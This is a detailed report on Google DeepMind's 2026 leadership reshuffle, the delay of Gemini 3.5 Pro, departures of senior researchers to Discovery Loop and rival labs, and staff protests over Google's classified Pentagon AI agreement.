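# The August 2026 change of leadership at Google DeepMind and the founding of Discovery Loop

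## What Google announced on 5 August 2026, and the organisation it changed

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Demis Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, would take over. Hassabis, a co-founder of the London company DeepMind and a winner of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's AI drug discovery company. The same day four of Google's best-known engineers and researchers, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, announced that they were leaving to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research.

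Google DeepMind develops Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models that work with text, images, sound and code. Google builds Gemini into its search engine, sells access to it through its cloud business and offers it to the public in the Gemini app, which had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026. The company wants Gemini to be a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence, but that summer it was struggling to keep Gemini at that level. Google had planned to release its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, in June, but had still not released it in early August.

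The news broke at the end of the working day in London. Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, the CEO of both Google and Alphabet, told employees about the change in the lab's leadership, and that word of Dean's exit followed within minutes. A week later, Kenrick Cai (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, that most of the lab's staff had learned of the change only as it became public. Dean wrote on X that the next day would be his last at Google, in posts reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable (2026). The company had grown from 25 employees to more than 190,000 during his time there.

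### The two memos

In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, two staff memos that Google published on its blog that day, Pichai and Hassabis presented the change as a division of labour. Pichai wrote that Google had to speed up its work and "stay focused on the AI frontier", and that it also had to help shape the future of AGI and science. Kavukcuoglu would take the first job and Hassabis the second.

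AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Neither man defined the term for his staff. Cai's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*, the first Reuters report of the day, explained it as a state of AI in which computers become essentially as smart as humans.

Pichai wrote that Hassabis had been spending a lot of time on engagements outside the company, and that the two had "been long discussing" a role in which he could give AGI his full attention. Hassabis would stay close to the lab's leaders and advise them on models and research. Pichai also repeated Hassabis's phrase that people now stand "in the foothills of the singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI begins to improve itself faster than people can follow.

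Pichai listed the lab's successes: customers wanted Flash, the smaller, faster kind of Gemini model; a cybersecurity model was in service; and people had downloaded Gemma, the models that Google lets anyone run on their own machines, more than 900 million times. He acknowledged that Google was "super focused on the areas where we need to improve", but did not name them. Kavukcuoglu would oversee the development of the Gemini models, frontier AI research, and the teams responsible for the Gemini app and for developers. Pichai justified the choice by citing Kavukcuoglu's 13 years at DeepMind, where he started the deep learning team and led the work on WaveNet, which generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from screen pixels.

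Pichai's announcement ended with the departures of Dean and Ghemawat. He wrote that Dean wanted to try something new after "an incredible 27-year run", and that the two were launching an independent public benefit corporation. Such a corporation is for-profit, but its directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. Google would be a founding investor and supply cloud computing, and the two companies would collaborate on research into machine learning systems and the infrastructure that supports them.

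In a more personal message, Hassabis told staff that he had worked towards AGI all his life and now felt that it was "close at hand". He had therefore decided to hand over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities" to have "the time and space to focus on the big picture". As chair, he would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" and advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders from Platform 37, the lab's new offices in London. He would also spend more time on Isomorphic Labs, because he had always thought that improving human health should be the first application of AI. He closed by saying that Google was "the only company that has the full stack", by which he meant every layer from infrastructure and cloud services to frontier models and applications.

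Both men also mentioned a "Josh", either to express confidence in him or to promise contact with him. This is Josh Woodward, the vice president who leads the Gemini app and Google Labs, which develops new AI products (Google staff profile, *Josh Woodward*).

Pichai thanked Dean and Ghemawat but did not mention Vinyals or Le, although Discovery Loop's website, which went live the same day, listed all four as founders. The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (2026) pointed out the omission. It matters because Vinyals was one of the three Gemini co-leads, the senior researchers who jointly directed the development of the models. The other two were Dean and Noam Shazeer. Shazeer had left for OpenAI in June, so the August departures left Google with none of the three. Hassabis did not mention the departures. Neither he nor Pichai mentioned Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was late; Hassabis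 wrote of "great progress" on new models and gave Gemini 4 as his example.

Kavukcuoglu also sent a memo, which Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* quoted. He told staff that the lab's mission "does not change". His main concern was having "the clearest possible path to delivering on our ambitious Gemini roadmap", and he said the lab would have to work with "absolute intention and velocity". Of the three executives, he was the most specific about what he wanted from employees in the coming months.

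Pichai announced the change in the lab's leadership and the exit of Dean and Ghemawat in a single memo, grouping them as "a few changes". A Google spokesperson said in a statement in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* that the two moves were not connected. Cai reported that Alphabet gave no details of what had prompted either move or why they coincided.

Pichai wrote on X that Hassabis was "stepping up" to his new posts, while the Axios headline described him as "stepping aside". Employees in the London office wondered which description was right, and Nolan reported that they asked whether he would keep any real influence over the lab's direction.

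### Posts and reporting lines, before and after

| Person | Before 5 August 2026 | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | CEO of Google DeepMind; head of Isomorphic Labs | Chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, with few direct reports; advises the lab's leaders and works with Pichai on AGI strategy; still head of Isomorphic Labs |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, reporting to Hassabis; chief AI architect of Google, reporting to Pichai | Senior vice president of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai; oversees Gemini models, frontier research, and the app and developer teams; still chief AI architect |
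| Josh Woodward | Vice president for Google Labs and the Gemini app; the app team belonged to Google DeepMind under Hassabis | Same post; Kavukcuoglu oversees the app team |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist of Google, reporting to Pichai; Gemini co-lead | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
| Oriol Vinyals | Vice president at Google DeepMind; Gemini co-lead | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
| Sanjay Ghemawat | Google Senior Fellow | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
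| Quoc Le | Researcher at Google; co-founder of Google Brain | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |

Nobody took over the title of CEO. Kavukcuoglu runs the lab as a senior vice president of Google, a rank he had already held for more than a year. Nolan (2026) pointed out the missing title that day in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. A Google spokesperson told Cai that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that Hassabis would explore research and strategy on the effects of AGI on society. His post as Alphabet's chief scientist was new. Neither published memo named a successor to Dean as chief scientist of Google.

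Five people with knowledge of the matter, speaking anonymously, told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had taken over supervision of Gemini's development more than a year before the announcement. Hassabis's memo supports their account. He wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads, "as they have been for a while". In August, Kavukcuoglu also took charge of the rest of the lab and gained the final say.

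At a lab-wide meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that their daily work would stay the same, according to three of Cai's sources. But some teams under the departing leaders had been unusually free to pursue research with no direct bearing on training Gemini, and Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams or their projects.

Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and Hassabis works in London. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that much of the lab's leadership would stay in London with Hassabis, and that the lab would keep separate leadership and its autonomy in research. Several employees doubted that it would. DeepMind had already tried for years to secure its independence from Google.

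### From two laboratories to one

Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010. He later recalled that many people at the time thought of general AI as science fiction. Google bought the company in 2014. Cai puts the price at around $650 million, while Reed Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, puts it at around $500 million. Hassabis continued to run DeepMind from London.

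By then Google already had its own AI laboratory, Google Brain, which Dean, Le and others had founded in the United States in 2011. Google Brain and DeepMind worked separately for about nine years after the purchase. Both produced research that much of the industry later relied on. Google researchers developed the transformer, the neural network design that underlies today's language models, and DeepMind did much to develop deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error.

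OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 surprised Google, and the company declared a "code red". In April 2023 it merged the two laboratories. Pichai and Hassabis told employees in *Google DeepMind* that one team with all of Google's computing resources would make faster progress than two. Hassabis (2023) added in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that the lab needed to simplify how it made decisions.

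The merger gave the leading figure of each old laboratory a top position. Hassabis became CEO, responsible for Google's most capable general AI systems. Dean became Google's chief scientist, serving both the merged lab and Google Research, the division that had included Google Brain. He reported to Pichai, not Hassabis, and his first task was to lead work on the series of multimodal models (models that handle several kinds of material, such as text and images) that became Gemini. The 2023 plans placed Kavukcuoglu one level down, as a research leader and head of a new scientific board that would oversee the direction of the lab's research. Hassabis and Dean held their positions for a little over three years, and both stepped out of them on the same day.

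Meanwhile, Google kept expanding the lab. Google Research was still a separate division under James Manyika, and some of its teams were building their own models. In April 2024 Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that those teams would move into Google DeepMind. He wanted to put the work that used the most computing power in one place and give Google's product groups a single point of contact when they needed a model. Google Research's Responsible AI teams also moved, to be closer to the models they checked. Google Research kept its work on computing systems (including quantum computers), the foundations of machine learning and algorithms, and applied science.

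On 17 October 2024, Pichai (2024) announced the next transfer in *The AI opportunity*, saying that the Gemini app team would join the lab under Hassabis. He described the app as "the direct consumer interface" to the newest Gemini models. He expected the move to get new models into the app sooner, bring what the app team learned from users back to the researchers, and help with post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves in use. The transfer made the lab, which had begun as a research company in London, responsible for a mass-market app. Woodward took charge of the app in April 2025.

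Google still had trouble turning good models into successful products, so on 11 June 2025 Pichai created the post of chief AI architect for Kavukcuoglu, made him a senior vice president and asked him to speed up the use of Gemini across the company's products. Babu and Cai (2025), in *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development*, reported from a memo seen by Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California, report to Pichai in the new post and stay on as the lab's chief technology officer. He still reported to Hassabis as chief technology officer, so he had two superiors for almost fourteen months, until the announcement of August 2026 left him with Pichai alone.

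## The delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro

Five months after Kavukcuoglu became chief AI architect, Google released Gemini 3 Pro. AI Scroll's *Google's Next Gemini Looks Imminent* (2026) dates the release to 18 November 2025. Pro is Google's name for its larger, more capable Gemini models. A week later, Bloomberg Law's *Google, the Sleeping Giant in Global AI Race, Now 'Fully Awake'* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 had won immediate praise for its reasoning and coding. Micah Hill-Smith, head of the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, later told Nolan that Google had briefly had "the smartest model in the world". OpenAI declared a "code red" of its own.

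Google updated the model to Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19 February 2026, but by April businesses were asking for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write, run and correct software over many steps. The Star's *Google's internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), a Bloomberg story, described Google's leaders as anxious about falling behind in such tools. Digital Today, citing Bloomberg's report, said that Google had spread its coding features over more than six differently branded products and that some of its own engineers preferred Claude Code.

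That month Anthropic also previewed a powerful new model, Claude Mythos. OpenAI followed with GPT-5.6. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that Google meanwhile formed a special team to improve Gemini's coding, with Kavukcuoglu and co-founder Sergey Brin directly involved. Gemini 3.5 Pro was supposed to be Google's answer to both rivals.

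### The missed release dates

Google announced the Gemini 3.5 series on 19 May 2026 at I/O, its annual developer conference, and released the smaller model, 3.5 Flash, that day. Google wrote in *Gemini 3.5* that employees were already using 3.5 Pro and that it looked forward to "rolling it out next month". Pichai gave the same target at the conference.

In Google's own tests, 3.5 Flash beat the older 3.1 Pro on several coding and agent benchmarks. But *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* noted that it cost three times as much as its predecessor, Gemini 3 Flash, and trailed the leading models on overall intelligence. Google still needed 3.5 Pro to compete for first place.

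Google had not released Gemini 3.5 Pro by the end of June. On 16 July Bloomberg reported that the model was months behind schedule because Google was trying to improve it, particularly at coding. Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues* identified the reporters as Julia Love and Davey Alba, who cited people familiar with the matter. June had ended only 16 days earlier, so "months" suggests that Google had once planned an earlier release. Many outsiders had expected the model at the May conference.

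Bloomberg also reported that Google had changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, but that the results "were disappointing". 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* (2026) inferred that Google had partly reset the model's development between the May announcement and the missed launch.

A second date passed the next day. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*, described social media rumours that Google would release the model on 17 July under the code name Cappuccino. Nolan also reported a missed date in mid-July. She counted three missed deadlines but dated only one other, in June. The June date is the most certain, because Google and Pichai both gave it publicly.

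Within a week of Bloomberg's report, Google released three more small models. InternetUA's *Google знову відклала Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) lists them as Gemini 3.6 Flash, the cheaper 3.5 Flash Lite and a cybersecurity model for selected partners. Google said it was testing 3.5 Pro with partners. When Alphabet presented its quarterly results on 22 July, Pichai told analysts he was excited about Google's progress at the frontier and confident that Gemini would remain a leading model.

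On 11 August the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026) that SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, thought Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. A day earlier, Nolan had quoted a Google spokesperson as saying that 3.5 Pro was still in testing.

Google then released two more Flash models, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September. Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) contrasted the release of 3.7 Flash with the continued absence of 3.5 Pro. On 3 September, Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon". Shao also cited a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough on Flash.

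*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a different flagship, Argon, on 30 September, and Google made it generally available on 13 October. *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (The News International, 2026) stated that Google had cancelled 3.5 Pro, but gave no source. Whether or not Google formally cancelled 3.5 Pro, Argon replaced it, almost eight months after Gemini 3.1 Pro.

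| Date | Model | Results reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles); 80.6% on SWE-Bench (repairs to real software), per AI Scroll |
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks at a computer's command line), per Google |
| July | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49% on DeepSWE (changes to existing software), against 37% for 3.5 Flash; 83% on OSWorld (operating a computer), per InternetUA |
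| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 74% on DeepSWE v1.1, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, per Shao |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% on DeepSWE v1.1, against 74.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 74.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, per The News International |

InternetUA did not specify which version of DeepSWE was used for the July scores, so the rise from 49% to 74% may be partly due to a change in the test.

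### Google's position in the summer of 2026

When Hassabis and Dean stepped down, Google's best model on sale was Gemini 3.6 Flash. Hill-Smith told Nolan that it ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on his company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. SemiAnalysis used the same index to rank Google eighth among AI laboratories. The improved 3.8 Flash ranked only tenth among individual models in early September, after Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had overtaken all of Google's models.

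These rankings compare a small, cheap Google model with rivals' largest ones, because Google had no current large model to enter. Google did much better on cost. In the DeepSWE v1.1 tests that Shao reported, 3.8 Flash cost an average of $2.36 per task, while Claude Opus 5 cost $11.84 for a similar score. Flash used more text and took more steps per task, but its low price more than offset this.

Demand was growing too. Google told investors in July that outside developers and businesses were sending its models about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. The Gemini app had 950 million monthly users, and revenue at Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI services to businesses, had grown by 82%, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

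Axios wrote in the same report that Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, had turned negative, largely because of its AI spending, and that the company was on course to spend $190 billion that year. It also reported that no Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose between many companies' models.

Hill-Smith thought Google could do very well in AI without the best model, because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the applications. OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on the quality of their models. The delay was therefore not an emergency for Google as a business, but it was more serious for Google DeepMind, whose main task was to build the best model.

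### The reported causes

Four news organisations interviewed people inside Google about its difficulties. Bloomberg spoke to ten current and former employees, Axios to six current and former employees of Google DeepMind, Fortune to three current employees and a former employee, and Reuters to seven people with knowledge of Gemini's development. Almost all of them spoke anonymously. Some may have spoken to more than one outlet, so adding the numbers together could count them more than once.

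All four outlets reported weakness in coding. Two people told Cai that Google had delayed the flagship by two months after internal tests showed it behind rivals in areas such as coding. Three engineers told Nolan that Google had failed to make coding a priority. One said the mistake dated from the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. An employee who had worked on training models gave Axios much the same account. A Google spokesperson acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve in coding and agents.

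This explanation is consistent with the praise for Gemini 3's coding in November 2025, because a model can write good code when asked and still do badly as an agent that must work through a large project alone. Hill-Smith said Google lagged significantly on tests of coding agents. By the summer of 2026 coding agents also mattered outside software, because Anthropic and OpenAI were using the same technology in products for office work.

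Employees also blamed Google's organisation. *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Google had to consider the interests of several layers of people before a release and do extra work to fit a model into Search, Maps and YouTube. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro* added that Google DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and the consumer product teams had overlapping coding projects. Four of Cai's sources said that bureaucracy made Google slower than its rivals to release models.

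Such delays may explain why Google noticed the problem late and had trouble agreeing on a response, but they do not explain why the late-June training data failed to help. Two of Cai's sources said that a shortage of computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left fewer resources for coding.

Google's public statements support the claim about computing. The company told investors in July that its computing supply remained constrained, and Pichai promised more infrastructure for training models and running products. The shortage also favoured Flash. People cited by the Wall Street Journal said that changing a Flash model takes less computing power than changing a Pro model, so several teams can try different ideas at once. Google also had a commercial reason to favour Flash, because customers wanted it and it was cheaper to run.

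Burnout among staff may have been a result of the delay as much as a cause. Based on its six interviews, Axios reported that poor morale was contributing to late releases. One engineer told Nolan that they had worked 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and that people burn out under constant pressure. But all four of Nolan's sources also said that technical difficulties and having to catch up again had hurt morale. Some of Axios' sources instead attributed the low morale to Google's contract with the Pentagon.

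Google denied that morale had caused the shortcomings of its models. It told Axios that fewer of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90% of people offered AI jobs accepted them. Neither figure measures how tired the remaining staff were, or how much the company lost when a senior researcher left.

Some outsiders thought that Hassabis's research interests had drawn attention away from coding. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, wrote in an X post quoted by Axios that Hassabis considered other research more important to his long-term goal, such as work on world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change. Cai wrote that Google DeepMind pursued a wider range of projects under Hassabis than its rivals did. Neither showed that this research took people or computing away from 3.5 Pro. Only one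 engineer told Nolan what Google had put ahead of coding, naming search and chat, which were commercial priorities.

### The link to the change of leadership

Google did not attribute the change in leadership to late models, but Cai concluded from interviews with seven people that the reorganisation was tied to Alphabet's effort to regain the lead. One of Nolan's engineers thought the trouble with the models "might have also contributed to speeding up some of these power shifts". The engineer said that when something at Google performs badly, the company usually responds with a large reorganisation that moves computing power and changes priorities.

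The timing and Pichai's instruction to speed up are consistent with the engineer's opinion, but neither Nolan nor Cai quoted anyone who had heard Pichai give the delay as his reason. The change is also hard to read as a punishment for the delay, because Pichai promoted Kavukcuoglu, the person most directly responsible for the late model. Kavukcuoglu was already supervising Gemini when 3.5 Pro fell behind, and two of Cai's sources said that Hassabis had begun handing over that work soon after the project started in 2023. The delay more likely hastened a transfer of power that was already under way.

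## Researchers leaving and joining Google DeepMind in 2026

Google lost some of its best-known researchers while it was trying to finish Gemini 3.5 Pro. David Silver left in January to start a company, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper moved to rival laboratories in the same week of June, and the four founders of Discovery Loop left in August. Other employees resigned in protest at an agreement Google signed with the Pentagon in April.

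**Notable departures, January to August 2026**

| Date | Person | Role at Google | Destination | Reason or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | David Silver | Google DeepMind researcher who led the work on AlphaGo, the Go-playing program | Ineffable Intelligence, his own start-up | Left after a sabbatical |
| 18 May (farewell note) | René Mayrhofer | Director for Android platform security, outside Google DeepMind | – | Protest at the Pentagon agreement and at Google's retreat from its climate goals |
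| 9 June | Alex Turner | Research scientist in AI safety at Google DeepMind | None; now works independently | Protest at the Pentagon agreement |
| 17 June | Noam Shazeer | Vice president of engineering; Gemini co-lead | OpenAI | Called the decision difficult and looked forward to working with OpenAI's team |
| 19 June | John Jumper | Vice president at Google DeepMind; co-creator of AlphaFold | Anthropic | Planned a break before starting |
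| 5 August | Jeff Dean | Chief scientist of Google; Gemini co-lead | Discovery Loop | Wanted to try something new, according to Pichai |
| 5 August | Oriol Vinyals | Vice president at Google DeepMind; Gemini co-lead | Discovery Loop | Wrote that Dean had challenged him to "take the next leap" |
| 5 August | Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le | Google Senior Fellow; researcher and co-founder of Google Brain | Discovery Loop | Founding the company with Dean |
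| Reported 10 August | Jonas Adler, Alexander Pritzel | Engineers in London who had worked on AlphaFold | Anthropic | Nolan quoted no statement from either |

Fortune (2026) reported that Silver had been on sabbatical for months before Google confirmed his departure, and that he never formally returned. According to British company records, Ineffable Intelligence dates from November 2025 and Silver became a director on 16 January. By the end of January, the company was recruiting researchers and looking for venture capital.

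### Shazeer, Jumper and the Gemini co-leads

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, had left Google and was running Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, when Google brought him back in 2024. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* (2026) puts the price of the deal at $2.7 billion. Several of his researchers came with him, according to Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026). Less than two years later, he announced on X that he was joining OpenAI.

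John Jumper announced in June that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after nearly nine years at the lab. He co-created AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and won the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry alongside Hassabis. AlphaFold had predicted more than 200 million protein structures and cut years off biological and medical research, according to Singh (2026) in the Reuters article *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Reuters dates his announcement to Friday 19 June, while The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* dates it to Thursday 18 June.

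Jumper was more famous outside the industry, but his best-known work was in biology. Shazeer's exit damaged Gemini more directly than Jumper's because Shazeer was one of its leaders.

Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer led Gemini together until Shazeer left on 17 June 2026, and Dean and Vinyals remained co-leads until August. Dean had led the work since the 2023 merger, and Google made Shazeer a co-lead after he returned in 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?*. Dean's LinkedIn profile gave his title as "Gemini overall co-technical lead", and Vinyals called himself "Gemini co-lead" on X. Cai wrote on 5 August that the three had led Gemini's development together "until recently". The Next Web wrote the same day that "both" co-leads had quit, meaning Dean and Vinyals, since Shazeer had already left.

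The evidence suggests that Gemini's co-leads were Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer. Some accounts also list Kavukcuoglu as a co-lead, but that was a separate title from the ones he held. He supervised Gemini's development for more than a year before the reshuffle as the lab's chief technology officer and Google's chief AI architect.

### Why people moved, and what Google paid to keep them

Employees told Nolan that rivals with plenty of cash were recruiting aggressively and that people were frustrated at being behind. Some engineers also wanted to join a laboratory before it went public, because shares granted before then can make an employee very rich. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, the month Shazeer joined, and hoped to complete it as early as September, according to IBTimes UK. These are colleagues' explanations of other people's decisions, though, and Shazeer's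 own post praised both the team he was leaving and the one he was joining.

Cade Metz of The New York Times, quoted in The Week's *Google* (2026), wrote that plentiful venture capital and the prospect of heading a company had drawn Dean away, as they had many other leading AI researchers. Much the same could be true of Silver, who also founded a company. Google can raise a researcher's salary, but as a large listed company it cannot offer shares in a business about to go public, or easily offer independence.

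One engineer told Nolan that Google was giving some staff large retention bonuses and extra shares, and that it had also raised pay earlier, when Meta was making aggressive offers to AI researchers. Nolan did not report the amounts or how many people received them. Employees said the payments had not made up for burnout. Google's spokesperson replied that people regularly move between technology companies, and that Google was focused on attracting people who shared the lab's mission.

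Google had told Axios that its acceptance rate was more than 90%, which suggests that it could still recruit. But that rate covers every level of seniority, so it could be high even if Google struggled to find researchers comparable to Shazeer. Google had tried to solve that problem with the Character.AI deal in 2024, but Shazeer stayed for less than two years.

### What the Pentagon agreement allows

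Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026, according to a person cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The agreement amended an existing contract. A Google spokesperson said the company would give the Pentagon access through an API, which lets a customer's own software use a model. Reuters reported that the Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google and other AI companies in 2025. The new terms cover classified networks, which the military uses for sensitive work such as planning missions and choosing targets for weapons.

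Google did not publish the contract. Public knowledge of its wording comes mainly from a report by The Information, a technology news site, which Reuters relayed but could not verify. According to that report, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The two sides agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google gets no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

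Legal experts doubted that the restrictions would bind anyone. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, interviewed Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at LawAI. Bullock thought that OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, unlike Google's, contained some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. He also read the clause on filters as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that blocked a lawful use. He added that the public had seen only part of OpenAI's contract, so other clauses might weaken its guarantee.

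Current American law lets the authorities buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, so the word "lawful" does not exclude doing so. Experts told Nolan that this amounts in practice to mass surveillance of Americans.

Most of Google's competitors had accepted similar terms, including OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products, and Anthropic went to court. Google therefore had reason to fear the consequences of refusing. It had also removed an obstacle to accepting in February 2025, when it deleted from its published AI principles a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms.

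### What staff demanded and how Google answered

Alex Turner tried to stop the deal two months before Google signed it. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a petition he organised in late February, which asked Dean to oppose any agreement that crossed basic "red lines". About 250 people from Google DeepMind and Google Research signed it. Turner then wrote a 25-page framework under which Google would not supply AI for systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, or let customers use its AI to profile people who were not already under investigation. A neutral auditor would check compliance with the weapons rule, and seven senior employees would advise on contracts.

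Turner sent the framework to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to junior colleagues, and Turner says he never received an assessment.

A later letter to Pichai went further, asking Google to refuse all classified work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that more than 600 employees had signed it, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents. The Next Web explained that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so Google could not see or limit what the military did with its models. The signatories thought refusal was the only guarantee against misuse. Turner, who had tried to write rules that would permit some military work, signed too. The letter became public on 27 April, the day Google signed the agreement.

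Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, replied in a memo the next day. "We have proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote (Miller, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, 2026). Walker did not directly confirm that the contract existed. He agreed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, and Google repeated that position in a statement (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Walker did not explain how Google would check what happened on a classified network, which was the signatories' main objection.

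On 11 February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it officially cited a lack of resources. Turner, who quotes Bloomberg's report of the withdrawal, accepted it as evidence that the review could stop some projects. But he argued that reviewers cannot weigh the harm of a use that the government never tells them about.

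Turner, who wrote *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, left on 9 June without another job. Mayrhofer had already resigned from the Android team, where he had worked since 2017, according to TechSpot. Collins took the headline *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* from Mayrhofer's farewell letter, which also criticised Google for abandoning its carbon-neutral goals. Axios reported in August that "multiple employees" had publicly said they resigned over the agreement, but did not name them. Andreas Kirsch, another Google DeepMind researcher, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Nolan described him as a critic but did not report that he had resigned.

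In May, some of the lab's London staff began a campaign for union recognition, which Nolan called the first formal campaign of its kind at a frontier AI laboratory. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. By August the two sides were arguing over which employees the union would represent.

Employee protests in 2018 led Google to let a Pentagon contract lapse. Under the contract, part of a programme called Project Maven, Google was helping to analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 employees petitioned against the work and at least a dozen quit, according to The Next Web. The 2026 letter had gathered about 1,000 signatures by early May, according to a researcher at the lab, and Google kept the agreement. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had since weakened tech workers' bargaining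 power. She said Google had also made it harder to organise by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network.

Dean's exit differs from these resignations. He had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner hoped he would also threaten to leave. But Dean stayed for more than three months after Google signed, and Pichai gave a different reason for his departure.

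### Was it an exodus?

Too few people were involved to fit either "exodus", the word in The Week's headline, or "Brain drain", a section heading in Cai's first report. The table has eleven names, and all of them except Mayrhofer worked on AI. Google DeepMind employs several thousand people, so even if all ten had belonged to the lab, it would have lost less than 1% of its staff. Many less prominent people will have left too, but by Google's own comparison fewer AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

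Google's comparison stops at the end of June, so it covers the month when Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves but not the exit of the four founders. It also gives a Gemini co-lead the same weight as a newly hired engineer, although the losses of 2026 were unusually concentrated among senior staff. All three Gemini co-leads announced their departures within seven weeks.

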